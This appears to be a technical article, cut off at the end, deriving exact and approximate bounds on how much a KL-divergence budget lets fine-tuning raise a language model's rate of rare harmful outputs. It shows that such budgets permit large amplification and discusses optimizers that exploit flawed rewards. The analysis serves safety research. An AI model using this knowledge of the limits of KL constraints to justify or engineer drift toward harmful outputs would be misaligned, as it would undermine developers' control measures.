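# Bounding the probability of a harmful event from a KL divergence budget

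## What a KL budget is and what it is meant to guarantee

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A KL budget is an upper limit on how far the distribution of a system's outputs may diverge from a fixed reference distribution. People who train language models use such limits to keep a model close to behaviour they already know while they optimize it for some score. They do this partly for safety, since if harmful outputs are very rare under the reference distribution, they should also be rare under a distribution close to it. The maximum probability of harm can be calculated exactly from the budget and the probability of harm under the reference distribution, without any assumptions about rewards, training or language models.

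Suppose a developer has a chat model that gives a harmful response to a certain request once in a million samples. One should expect small but nonzero rates from a model with safety training. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five such models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as an example of harm probabilities that are worth knowing but too small to find by plain sampling. Such probabilities matter when a model gets many queries. At a million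 queries a day, a probability of 10⁻⁶ means one harmful output a day on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a model that looks safe in a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information among billions of requests.

Now the developer trains the model further to score higher on some reward. The reward is imperfect, so some harmful outputs may score well, and nobody can list in advance which outputs the training will make more common. The developer controls only the size of the shift, for example by requiring the new output distribution to stay within 10 nats of the old one (a nat is a unit of KL divergence, explained below). If the probability of a harmful output was one in a million before this training, will it still be small afterward?

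### Measuring the shift

The base distribution P is the reference distribution over outputs, which the developer trusts to cause harm rarely. The selected distribution Q is the distribution over outputs after optimization, selection or fine-tuning. For now, both are distributions over complete responses to a single prompt. The harm event H is the set of outputs that count as harmful, and can be any set. The base harm rate is p = P(H), and the harm rate after the shift is q = Q(H). In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), the bad event is a wrong response that an automated checker accepts, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

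For a single output y, the density ratio is Q(y)/P(y), the factor by which the shift has made y more or less common. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over outputs drawn from Q:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y) / P(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose Q is generating the outputs, but an observer does not know whether the source is P or Q. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret the KL divergence as the amount of evidence for Q that this observer can expect to collect.

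With only two outcomes the sum has two terms. Let harm have probability 0.01 under P and 0.10 under Q. The density ratio for harm is 10, its logarithm is 2.303, and weighting by 0.10 gives 0.230. For no harm the ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909, its logarithm is −0.095, and weighting by 0.90 gives −0.086. The total is 0.144. The general formula for two outcomes is the binary KL,

d(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ),

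and most of what follows rests on it. The 0.144 is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits instead: one nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same shift comes to 0.208 bits. Papers differ in which they use, and a budget of "10" is a good deal tighter in bits than in nats.

Another common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. In the example it is 0.09. For rare harms it is a poor instrument. If harm goes from one in a million to one in a hundred and nothing else about the distribution changes, the total variation distance is just under 0.01, which looks like nothing, while the density ratio on harm is 10,000. Cohen and colleagues also prove something awkward about limits on total variation distance: the only actions that gain probability under such a limit are the ones that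 are optimal for the reward, which is exactly what one does not want when the reward is wrong. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted one. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a rule, possibly random, that picks actions. For a language model it amounts to the output distribution.)

The KL divergence is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio. A single output can therefore have an enormous ratio and add little to the total if it is rare under Q.

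### Why the order of the arguments matters

D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) are different quantities. In the two-outcome example, the reversed divergence is 0.071 nats, about half the original 0.144. The gap can be much larger in other cases.

D(Q‖P) is an average under Q, so outputs that are common under Q and rare under P add a lot to it. If Q gives positive probability to an output that P never produces, the density ratio there is infinite, which makes the whole divergence infinite and rules out such a Q under any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL for safety, since a bad outcome that is impossible under the base policy remains impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, makes the same observation for single responses. Q can, however, drop outputs that are common under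 P while keeping the divergence small. If Q never produces something that P produces half the time, and otherwise keeps P's proportions, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

D(Q‖P) is the right direction for limiting harm. D(P‖Q) is infinite whenever Q omits something that P can produce, so a model that had stopped giving harmful responses altogether would exceed every finite budget on D(P‖Q). That direction is useful for other purposes. Angell and colleagues estimate rare harms by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting the results. The unsafe version must cover everything the original might generate, so they require a finite KL divergence with the original model as the first argument.

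The guarantee about impossible outcomes rarely applies to language models. A language model normally computes the probability of each next token with a softmax function, which in exact arithmetic never returns zero, so nearly every harmful text has some positive probability under P, however small. The budget's usefulness therefore depends on how tightly it limits the probability of outcomes that are improbable but possible under P.

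### Selection measured in bits

The size of a KL divergence is easier to picture if we think of the shift from P to Q as selection, where Q keeps only the outputs in some set A and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If A has probability 2⁻ᵇ under P, every output in A becomes 2ᵇ times more likely under Q. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio under Q, and the ratio is the same for every output in A, so the divergence is log₂ 2ᵇ = b bits. For example, restricting a model to a set of outputs with probability 1/1,024 gives a KL divergence of 10 bits, or 6.9 nats.

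No cheaper way exists to get all the probability into A. Write P_A for P restricted to A and rescaled. For any Q that lies wholly inside A,

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_A) + ln( 1 / P(A) ),

and the first term on the right is zero only when Q = P_A. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has this result for the set of valid responses to a task: the base model conditioned on validity is the closest distribution in KL divergence among those that produce valid responses only.

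The same calculation in reverse shows what a given budget allows. Ten nats are enough to confine a model entirely to a set of outputs that it would otherwise produce about once in e¹⁰, or 22,026, tries. Twenty nats are enough for a set with a probability of about one in 485 million. These budgets are realistic, since Cohen and colleagues gave their experimental agents 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

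Let A be the harm event itself. Making harm certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 nats for p = 10⁻⁶. A budget of 20 nats therefore guarantees nothing about this harm. A budget of 10 nats rules out certainty, but we still need to find how far below 1 it keeps q.

### Where budgets arise

The best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason for adding a KL term, which is that the reward model has errors and a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit them. The reference is usually the model before this stage of training. Not all developers still use a KL term. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement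 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs for reasoning that work without one. It describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward. A model trained without the term may still end up near its base distribution, but this is not guaranteed.

A KL budget can also limit a model as it generates text, without training. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a capable model that may have memorized copyrighted books with a weaker, safe model trained only on openly licensed text. The harmful event is copying a protected text. At each token, the method samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, with weights that keep the output within a KL budget K of the safe model. The user picks K, and the limit holds for every prompt.

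Best-of-n sampling looks unrelated at first. One draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, and no KL term appears anywhere. But Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves, under assumptions about how the reward relates to the responses, that the resulting distribution lies within ln n − (n − 1)/n nats of the base. For n = 1,000 that is 5.9 nats, about one nat less than the cost of keeping strictly to the top thousandth of responses. Choosing n thus fixes a budget in advance, and it takes some 60,000 samples before this budget reaches 10 nats. (Best-of-n also limits the density ratio directly, which gives a stronger guarantee on harm than its KL divergence does.)

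### A budget and a penalty

RLHF as usually practised has no K. There is a difference between

- a hard budget: maximize the expected reward under Q, subject to D(Q‖P) ≤ K;
- a penalty: maximize the expected reward under Q minus β·D(Q‖P), for some chosen coefficient β.

Mroueh gives solutions of the same form for the penalty and the hard budget. Each output's probability is its base probability times an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With the penalty above, Q(y) is proportional to P(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. Under a hard budget that binds, the same formula holds with β set so that the divergence equals K. A suitable β therefore exists for each such K, but finding it requires knowing the reward and the base distribution. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) treats a related problem in which the KL divergence is between distributions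 of viewpoints in a model's answers. There too, a penalty can reproduce a given constraint, but the tolerance that corresponds to a given penalty is calculated from the solution afterwards.

For example, let β = 0.1, and let the reward be 1 on a set of responses with base probability 10⁻⁴ and 0 on all others. The formula puts 69% of the probability on the rewarded set, at a divergence of 5.7 nats. If the reward is 2 instead of 1 and the penalty coefficient β stays the same, nearly all the probability goes to the rewarded set and the divergence rises to 9.2 nats.

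If the reward has a known range R, the penalty does imply a ceiling on the divergence. The optimal Q must do at least as well as P on the penalized objective, so β·D(Q‖P) cannot exceed the gain in reward, which is at most R. D(Q‖P) is therefore at most R/β, or 10 nats for a reward between 0 and 1 with β = 0.1. But Mroueh notes that most reward models are unbounded by construction, and training may not reach the optimum. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token and found that it became "swamped and ignored" once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, so they built a hard budget into the policy instead. It is still possible to measure a penalty-trained model's divergence from the base after training and use that number as K, but the guarantee then covers only that model, not others trained the same way.

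### The intuition to be tested

Cohen and colleagues argue for KL limits in their introduction by saying that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". They treat this as the favorable case, and their theorems address the concern that the base policy may only imitate the one people trust. The claim is plausible because the divergence grows when Q makes outcomes common that are rare under P. But it gives no numbers, and "unlikely" could mean one in a million or one in ten.

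Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that KL regularization does not fix a misspecified reward when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, that is, when very large errors are not rare enough. This is a reason for caution, but their result is about rewards rather than the probability of harm, so it does not settle whether a KL budget bounds that probability. A more direct reason is that the KL divergence is computed without reference to H. Multiplying a one-in-a-million probability by a given factor uses the same amount of the budget whether the answer is brilliant or catastrophic. Moya and colleagues similarly observe that regularization in general uses no information about which accepted responses are correct, so it cannot guarantee that wrong ones become rarer while correct ones do not.

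The protection must therefore come entirely from two numbers, the base harm rate p and the budget K. To measure it, we assume that the optimizer may choose any Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ K, including the one that makes harm most likely. The permitted harm probability, q*, is the largest harm probability that any such Q can have, and a Q that attains it is a worst-case distribution.

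## The exact bound: reducing every output to harm or no harm

The KL divergence is a sum over all possible outputs, and a language model has far more of those than anyone could list. For the probability of harm, though, all that matters about an output is whether it is in H. So we can sort the outputs into two groups, harmful and safe, and compare P and Q on the total probability of each group. The KL divergence between these totals is the binary KL, and it is never larger than the divergence between the full distributions:

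d(q‖p) ≤ D(Q‖P) ≤ K.

The second inequality is just the budget. The first needs a proof, which is short.

### The proof

The main tool is the log-sum inequality. Take non-negative numbers a₁, a₂, … with total a, and positive numbers b₁, b₂, … with total b. Then

Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ a ln(a/b).

This follows from the fact that ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Let x be aᵢ/bᵢ divided by a/b, and multiply both sides by aᵢ:

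aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) − aᵢ ln(a/b) ≥ aᵢ − bᵢ·(a/b).

When we sum these over all i, the right side is a − b·(a/b), which is zero, and the left side is the difference between the two sides of the log-sum inequality. Equality requires every ratio aᵢ/bᵢ to be the same.

To apply this to the harmful outputs, let the aᵢ be their probabilities under Q and the bᵢ their probabilities under P. The totals are q and p, so the harmful outputs contribute at least q ln(q/p) to D(Q‖P). The safe outputs have totals 1 − q and 1 − p, so they contribute at least (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The two contributions add up to D(Q‖P), and the two lower limits add up to d(q‖p). (Outputs that P never produces cause no trouble, since a Q with a finite divergence never produces them either.)

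We can also write down exactly what the grouping leaves out. Let Q_H and P_H be the two distributions restricted to harmful outputs and rescaled, and Q_S and P_S the same for safe outputs. Then

D(Q‖P) = d(q‖p) + q·D(Q_H‖P_H) + (1 − q)·D(Q_S‖P_S).

The first term measures the change in how often harm occurs. The other two measure changes in which harmful outputs and which safe outputs appear. Those changes use up the KL budget without making harm more likely, so an optimizer that maximizes the probability of harm leaves both terms at zero.

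The proof also works with more than two groups. In general, summarizing outcomes never increases the KL divergence between two distributions, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) describe the theorem as folklore in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, and statisticians have long used the two-group case. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) uses it to derive Fano's inequality, which limits how often one can correctly guess a hidden value from data. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) apply the same reduction to other divergences in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*. The 2018 and 2026 papers both write P for the distribution whose event probability they bound, which is Q here, so their formulas need relabelling.

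### Finding the permitted harm probability

We now know that the harm probability q of any distribution within the budget satisfies d(q‖p) ≤ K. The permitted harm probability q* is therefore at most the largest q between p and 1 that satisfies this inequality. (The next part of the argument shows that some distribution reaches it, so the two are equal.)

To see that this largest q is well defined, hold p fixed and let q vary. The binary KL is zero at q = p, and its slope is

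ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ),

which is positive whenever q is above p and keeps growing as q rises. So d(q‖p) climbs steadily from 0 at q = p to ln(1/p) at q = 1. If K is below ln(1/p), the curve crosses the level K exactly once, and the crossing point is q*. If K is ln(1/p) or more, every q is allowed and q* = 1.

The condition q ≥ p is needed because the curve also rises as q falls below p, so for a small K there can be a second solution below p. For rare harms, lowering the probability requires much less divergence than raising it. With p = 0.001, removing harm altogether requires ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, while making it certain requires 6.9 nats. A KL budget therefore hardly ever prevents a rare harm from becoming rarer.

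No formula gives q* in elementary functions of p and K, but bisection finds it quickly. It starts with the interval from p to 1, computes the binary KL at the midpoint, and keeps the lower half if the result exceeds K and the upper half otherwise. For p = 0.001 and K = 1, the first two midpoints are 0.5005 and 0.251, where the binary KL is 2.76 and 1.17, both above K. The next two, 0.126 and 0.188, give 0.49 and 0.82, both below K, so after four steps q* lies between 0.188 and 0.251. Twenty steps shrink the interval to a width of about a millionth, around 0.2211. The upper end of the final interval is the safe value to report as the bound, since the lower end may be slightly too small.

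Code borrowed from statistics can solve for the wrong argument of the binary KL. Statisticians often invert the binary KL to estimate an unknown error rate from an observed one, and Seldin's (2026) textbook, *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains how to do this by binary search. That search solves for the second argument given the first, whereas bounding the probability of harm requires solving for the first given the second. With a known probability of 0.001 and a budget of 1, a routine written for the statistical problem returns 0.635 instead of 0.221.

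For a base harm rate of one in a thousand, q* grows with the budget like this:

| Budget K (nats) | Permitted harm probability q* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.534 |
| 5 | 0.797 |
| 6.91 | 1 |

Even a tenth of a nat, which sounds like almost nothing, allows harm to become 37 times more common.

For the developer whose model gave a harmful response once in a million samples before being trained within a budget of 10 nats, p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 10, so q* is 0.763. The trained model could give harmful responses about three times in four and still be within the budget. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that outcomes unlikely under the base distribution "remain very unlikely", since a 10-nat budget does not guarantee that for an outcome with a base probability of one in a million.

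A developer may instead want to fix the highest acceptable harm probability, ε, and find how small the base rate has to be. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) studies this question for control systems, where the "harm" is breaking a constraint and the base distribution is an engineer's model of the uncertainty. The paper uses the term "perturbed risk level" for the largest base probability that keeps the worst case at or below ε. For a KL budget K, this is the p below ε at which d(ε‖p) = K. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the base rate must be at most about 1.8 in a million.

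*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of methods that plan for the worst distribution near a given one, notes that bisection can also find this adjusted level. If the base rate is already known, a single check that d(ε‖p) is at least K is enough.

### The distribution that reaches the bound

So far q* is only an upper limit, and one might hope that a cleverer proof would lower it. It would not, because for any base distribution with harm rate p we can write down a Q that is within the budget and has harm probability exactly q*:

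Q = q*·P_H + (1 − q*)·P_S.

Q produces a harmful output with probability q* and a safe one otherwise, and it keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same as under P. Every harmful output becomes more likely, with its probability multiplied by q*/p, and every safe output becomes less likely, with its probability multiplied by (1 − q*)/(1 − p). Since Q_H = P_H and Q_S = P_S, the last two terms of the decomposition above are zero, and D(Q‖P) = d(q*‖p). When K is below ln(1/p), this equals K.

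Take a model with four possible outputs. Three are safe, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.199, and one is harmful, with probability 0.001. The budget is 1 nat, so q* is 0.221 as before. The harmful output becomes 221 times more likely, and the safe ones shrink to 0.780 of their old probabilities:

| Output | P | Worst-case Q | Density ratio | Q × ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first | 0.500 | 0.390 | 0.780 | −0.097 |
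| Safe, second | 0.300 | 0.234 | 0.780 | −0.058 |
| Safe, third | 0.199 | 0.155 | 0.780 | −0.039 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.221 | 221 | 1.194 |

The last column adds up to 1.000, so this Q uses the whole budget.

Now suppose the optimizer's objective also depends on which safe output appears, and it picks the probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.179 and 0.221 instead. The probability of harm is the same to three decimals, but the KL divergence is 1.021 nats, which is over budget. The extra 0.02 nats come from shifting probability among the safe outputs. To get back within the budget, the optimizer has to either shift less probability among them or reduce the probability of harm.

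For a budget below ln(1/p), the worst-case distribution is unique, since any other Q with harm probability q* has a larger divergence. It exists for every base distribution with the given p, however the probability is spread within H and outside it, so no bound that depends only on p and K can be tighter than q*. Liu and colleagues reach a matching conclusion by comparing two distributions using test functions that take one value on the event and another off it. They show that the best such comparison gives exactly the binary KL.

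q* is an upper bound on the probability of harm, not a forecast. A real training run will almost certainly change which safe outputs appear, since that is usually the point of training, and the part of the KL budget used for this can't also go towards making harm more likely. But we can't know in advance how large that part will be. Better guarantees need more information, such as a limit on the largest density ratio or some knowledge of what the reward favours.

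### When harm can be certain

At q = 1 the binary KL is ln(1/p), which matches the earlier calculation of the KL divergence needed to make harm certain. A budget smaller than this keeps the probability of harm below 1, but a budget of ln(1/p) or more places no limit on it.

For a base rate of one in a thousand, the threshold is 6.91 nats. The guarantee becomes very weak well before the budget reaches it. At 6.8 nats, q* is already 0.99.

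Above the threshold, the worst case is no longer unique. With p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 20, making harm certain leaves 6.2 nats, which can be used to shift probability among harmful outputs, for example toward the most damaging ones. This leftover matters if "harmful" covers everything from a rude reply to working instructions for a weapon. We can account for it by defining H more narrowly and recalculating the bound with the smaller base rate.

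### The dual form

The same bound has a second form that needs no equation-solving. For every λ above 0,

q ≤ [ K + ln(1 + p(e^λ − 1)) ] / λ.

To derive it, multiply the probability of each harmful output under P by e^λ, leave the safe ones alone, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Call the result P_λ. The rescaling divides by Z = 1 + p(e^λ − 1). Writing out the KL divergence of Q from this new distribution gives

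D(Q‖P_λ) = D(Q‖P) − λq + ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so λq ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln Z. Replacing D(Q‖P) by K and dividing by λ gives the bound.

This is a special case of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard result about KL divergence. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states that, for a general function f, the largest value over all Q of the average of f under Q minus D(Q‖P) is the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Here f is λ on harmful outputs and 0 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues derive the same inequality from the binary KL by replacing its entropy term with a straight line that lies above it.

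Every λ gives a valid bound, but some are much better than others. In the four-output example, λ = 3 gives 0.340, λ = 5 gives 0.228 and λ = 10 gives 0.414. The best choice is

λ* = ln( q*(1 − p) / (p(1 − q*)) ),

which is 5.65 here and gives 0.221, exactly q*. The quantity inside the logarithm is the factor by which the odds of harm rise, about 284. At this λ, P_λ is the worst-case distribution itself, so nothing in the derivation is lost. If the budget is at or above ln(1/p), no finite λ is best: the bound approaches 1 as λ grows.

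In practice one would search for λ* numerically. This is safer than solving for q* directly, because a search that stops early still gives a valid bound, though a slightly high one. Choosing λ in terms of p and K also gives an explicit formula. For instance, λ = ln(1/p) gives a simple expression that is useful when harm is rare.

Wolf and McMahon (2026), in *Relative Entropy-Bounded Ambiguous Chance Constraints for Robust Planning in Nonlinear Systems*, use this form for spacecraft guidance. Their base distribution is a Gaussian approximation to the spacecraft's position and velocity, Q is the unknown true distribution, and the harm event is leaving a set of acceptable states. They note that a unique best λ exists and that the bound falls back to the base risk as the divergence goes to zero. They calculate K, rather than choosing it, from the errors made by treating the spacecraft's motion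 as linear. The calculation needs an upper limit on those errors, but in general no finite limit exists, so they set one by rule of thumb. The bound on risk is exact for a given K, but the accuracy of their K depends on that limit.

The dual form also shows that KL-penalized training could produce the worst-case distribution, because P_λ has the same form as the optimum of that training. If the reward were 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, training to the optimum with a penalty coefficient of β = 1/λ* (0.177 in the example) would produce the worst case exactly. A reward only loosely correlated with harm leads to less harm at the same divergence, but how much less depends on the correlation, which the developer does not know.

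### Harm that comes in degrees

A yes/no harm event is often too crude. Suppose that each output y has a severity s(y) between 0 and 1, where 0 is harmless and 1 is the worst possible, and that we want to limit the average severity under Q. Corollary 2 of Gerchinovitz and colleagues shows that the same inequality holds with average severities in place of probabilities:

d( average severity under Q ‖ average severity under P ) ≤ D(Q‖P).

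The proof turns the severities into a yes/no event. After each output y, we draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the output, and declare harm if U is at most s(y). An output of severity 0.3 then counts as harm 30% of the time, so the probability of declared harm equals the average severity. Adding U does not change the KL divergence, because U has the same distribution whether the output came from P or Q. The bound for events therefore applies to declared harm. If the average severity is 0.001 under P and the budget is 1 nat, the average severity under Q is at most 0.221.

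But this time there may be no Q that reaches the bound. The worst case for declared harm would raise the probability of every pair (y, U) that counts as harm and lower that of every other pair. An output of severity 0.3 belongs to pairs of both kinds, and their probabilities must rise or fall together because Q changes only the distribution of outputs, not that of U. So if the base distribution gives any probability to severities strictly between 0 and 1, and the budget is above zero and below the threshold, the true worst case is lower than the bound.

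The gap can be large. Suppose the only harmful output has probability 0.002 and severity 0.5. The average severity is again 0.001, so the bound for 1 nat is still 0.221. But by the exact calculation, this output's probability can rise to at most 0.251, which gives an average severity of at most 0.126. If every output has severity 0.001, no shift in the distribution can change the average, yet the bound is still 0.221. Seldin similarly notes that an inequality for averages of repeated measurements is loose when the measurements hardly vary.

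The true worst case for graded harm multiplies each output's base probability by e^(λs(y)) and rescales, with λ set so that the divergence equals K. Unlike in the two-group case, outputs of different severity then rise or fall by different factors. The dual form carries over as well, with the average of e^(λs) under P inside the logarithm:

average severity under Q ≤ [ K + ln( average of e^(λs) under P ) ] / λ.

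Minimizing the right side over λ again gives the exact worst case, but this requires knowing the distribution of severity under P, while the simpler bound requires only the average severity.

*Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) finds that when the budget K is very small, the worst-case average severity exceeds the base average by about √(2VK), where V is the variance of the severity under P. For a given average, this variance is largest when every severity is either 0 or 1. Treating graded harm as a yes/no event with the same average is therefore pessimistic, so it is safe when the distribution of severity is unknown.

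These results require severity to have a known maximum. If severity runs from 0 to M, divide it by M, apply the bound and multiply the result by M. Without a maximum, the answer depends on how quickly large severities become rare under P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey with the same title as the 2019 review, covers the case of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ, whose average can rise by at most σ√(2K) under a budget of K. For heavy-tailed severities, the average of e^(λs) under P is infinite for every positive λ, so the dual form gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues found the same problem with heavy-tailed errors in a reward, where the average can become arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is small.

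## Why the permitted harm falls only with the logarithm of the base rate

Bisection finds q* for any given p and K, but it doesn't show how q* changes as harm gets rarer. Gerchinovitz and colleagues write the exact solution as an inverse function and then dismiss it as "unreadable", which is their reason for working with simpler bounds. The simplest one fits on a line and holds for every p strictly between 0 and 1:

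q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The budget appears directly in this formula, while the base harm rate appears only through its logarithm. Making harm a thousand times rarer under the base distribution therefore improves the guarantee by much less than a factor of a thousand. How much less depends on how close this bound is to q*, so we need to derive the bound and then compare it with a lower bound on q*.

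### The one-line bound

Start from the binary KL and separate the logarithms that involve p from those that do not:

d(q‖p) = q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q).

Here h(q) = q ln(1/q) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − q)) is the binary entropy, which measures in nats how uncertain a yes/no event with probability q is. It is zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and peaks at ln 2, or 0.693, when q = 1/2. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right side smaller:

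d(q‖p) ≥ q ln(1/p) − h(q) ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2.

Every Q within the budget has d(q‖p) ≤ K. Putting K on the left and solving for q gives the bound.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove this for averages over several pairs of distributions and events, and harm under a KL budget is the case with a single pair. The result belongs to the same family as Fano's inequality. Suppose a hidden value is equally likely to be any of a million possibilities, so a blind guess is right with probability 10⁻⁶. If the data carry 1 nat of information about the value, then by this bound the best guess is right at most 12% of the time. The arithmetic is the same if we replace "the guess is right" with "the output is harmful".

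There is a matching bound from below. When q is at least p,

d(q‖p) = q ln(1/p) + q ln q + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ q ln(1/p),

because neither of the last two terms can be positive. Harm with probability q therefore never requires more than q ln(1/p) nats. For budgets up to ln(1/p), this puts the permitted harm probability between two simple expressions:

K / ln(1/p) ≤ q* ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

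Some distribution within the budget gives the harmful event a probability of K/ln(1/p), so no proof that uses only p and K can establish an upper bound that falls faster as p shrinks.

Setting λ = ln(1/p) in the dual form of the exact bound gives nearly the same formula. The expression inside the logarithm becomes 1 + p(1/p − 1) = 2 − p, so ln(2 − p) replaces ln 2. The two versions are practically equal for rare harms but differ for common events. At p = 1/2, the ln 2 version never gives a bound below 1, while the ln(2 − p) version gives 0.585 for a budget close to zero.

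### The price of a rarer harm

Suppose a system produces a harmful output with probability q, keeping the base proportions among harmful outputs, and otherwise responds exactly as the base model would. If it produced harm on every response, its KL divergence from the base model would be ln(1/p) nats, where p is the base model's probability of harm. When it responds as the base model would, the divergence is zero. The KL divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts, so the system's divergence is at most q ln(1/p). With a budget of K nats, it can therefore set q to K/ln(1/p).

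Making harm a thousand times rarer adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the price of certainty. The addition is the same wherever we start, so it matters less and less in proportion. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the price, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. The next factor of a thousand raises it by half, and the one after that by a third. For a budget of 1 nat, this is the result:

| Base harm rate p | ln(1/p) | K/ln(1/p) | Exact q* | (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | q*/p |
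|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 0.145 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 221 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.123 | 95,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.082 | 59 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 43 billion |

From the first row to the last, harm becomes a billion times rarer under P, but the permitted harm probability falls only by a factor of about five. With the 10-nat budget used earlier, q* is 0.763 for a one-in-a-million harm, 0.516 for one in a billion and 0.386 for one in a trillion.

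Working through two of these rows shows why a much smaller p reduces the permitted harm so little. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 1, the worst-case distribution makes each harmful output 95,000 times more likely, and the logarithm of that ratio is 11.5. Harmful outputs appear 9.5% of the time, so they contribute 1.09 nats, and the safe outputs bring the total back down to 1. At p = 10⁻⁹ the logarithm of the ratio is 17.9. Each harmful output then adds about 1.6 times as much to the KL divergence, so making harm a thousand times rarer under P makes the permitted probability of harm only about 1.6 times smaller.

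The amplification q*/p, shown in the last column of the table, grows without bound as p approaches zero, because q* is at least K/ln(1/p). Dividing by p gives q*/p ≥ K/(p ln(1/p)), and p ln(1/p) shrinks to zero with p. A fixed KL budget therefore can't guarantee that harm becomes, for example, at most a hundred times more likely unless the base rate is also specified.

*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a 2024 forum post on AI safety, proposes running a powerful model within a KL limit of a safer one. It states the K/ln(1/p) scaling and calls the resulting bounds on catastrophe "very weak". A comment under the post gives the example of a harm with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the safe model, for which the penalty is only the logarithm of a trillion, or 27.6 nats.

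Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, prove the corresponding limit as p goes to zero with K fixed. They study classifiers that must work on data somewhat different from their training data, so the "harm" is a classification error and Q is the shifted data distribution. If q* did not also go to zero, q* ln(1/p) would eventually exceed the budget. As q* goes to zero, every other term in the binary KL vanishes, so q* ln(1/p) tends to K. They contrast this with other divergences from a related family, under which the probability of a rare event can grow far less, which matters when choosing which divergence to limit.

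q* ln(1/p) approaches its limit of 1 slowly, with values of 1.53, 1.31, 1.22 and 1.18 in the four rows of the table. Even for a one-in-a-trillion harm, the short formula K/ln(1/p) is still 15% too low. The formula is useful for understanding how q* scales, but it can't serve as a guarantee because it is a lower bound on q*.

The permitted harm probability q* depends directly on the budget K but only on the logarithm of the base harm rate p, so halving K lowers q* about as much as squaring p. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 1, q* is 0.095. Halving K lowers it to 0.051, while squaring p, from one in a million to one in a trillion, lowers it to 0.043. Developers who can choose between a tighter budget and a safer base model will usually find the budget easier to change, though tightening it may lose some of the benefit of the optimization.

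Because q* depends only weakly on p, the guarantee doesn't need a precise estimate of p at budgets like K = 1. A developer who believes that p is 10⁻⁶ when it is really 10⁻⁵ has underestimated the base risk tenfold, but correcting the error only raises q* from 0.095 to 0.118. Estimating p for a real model is still difficult.

### A sharper bound for small budgets

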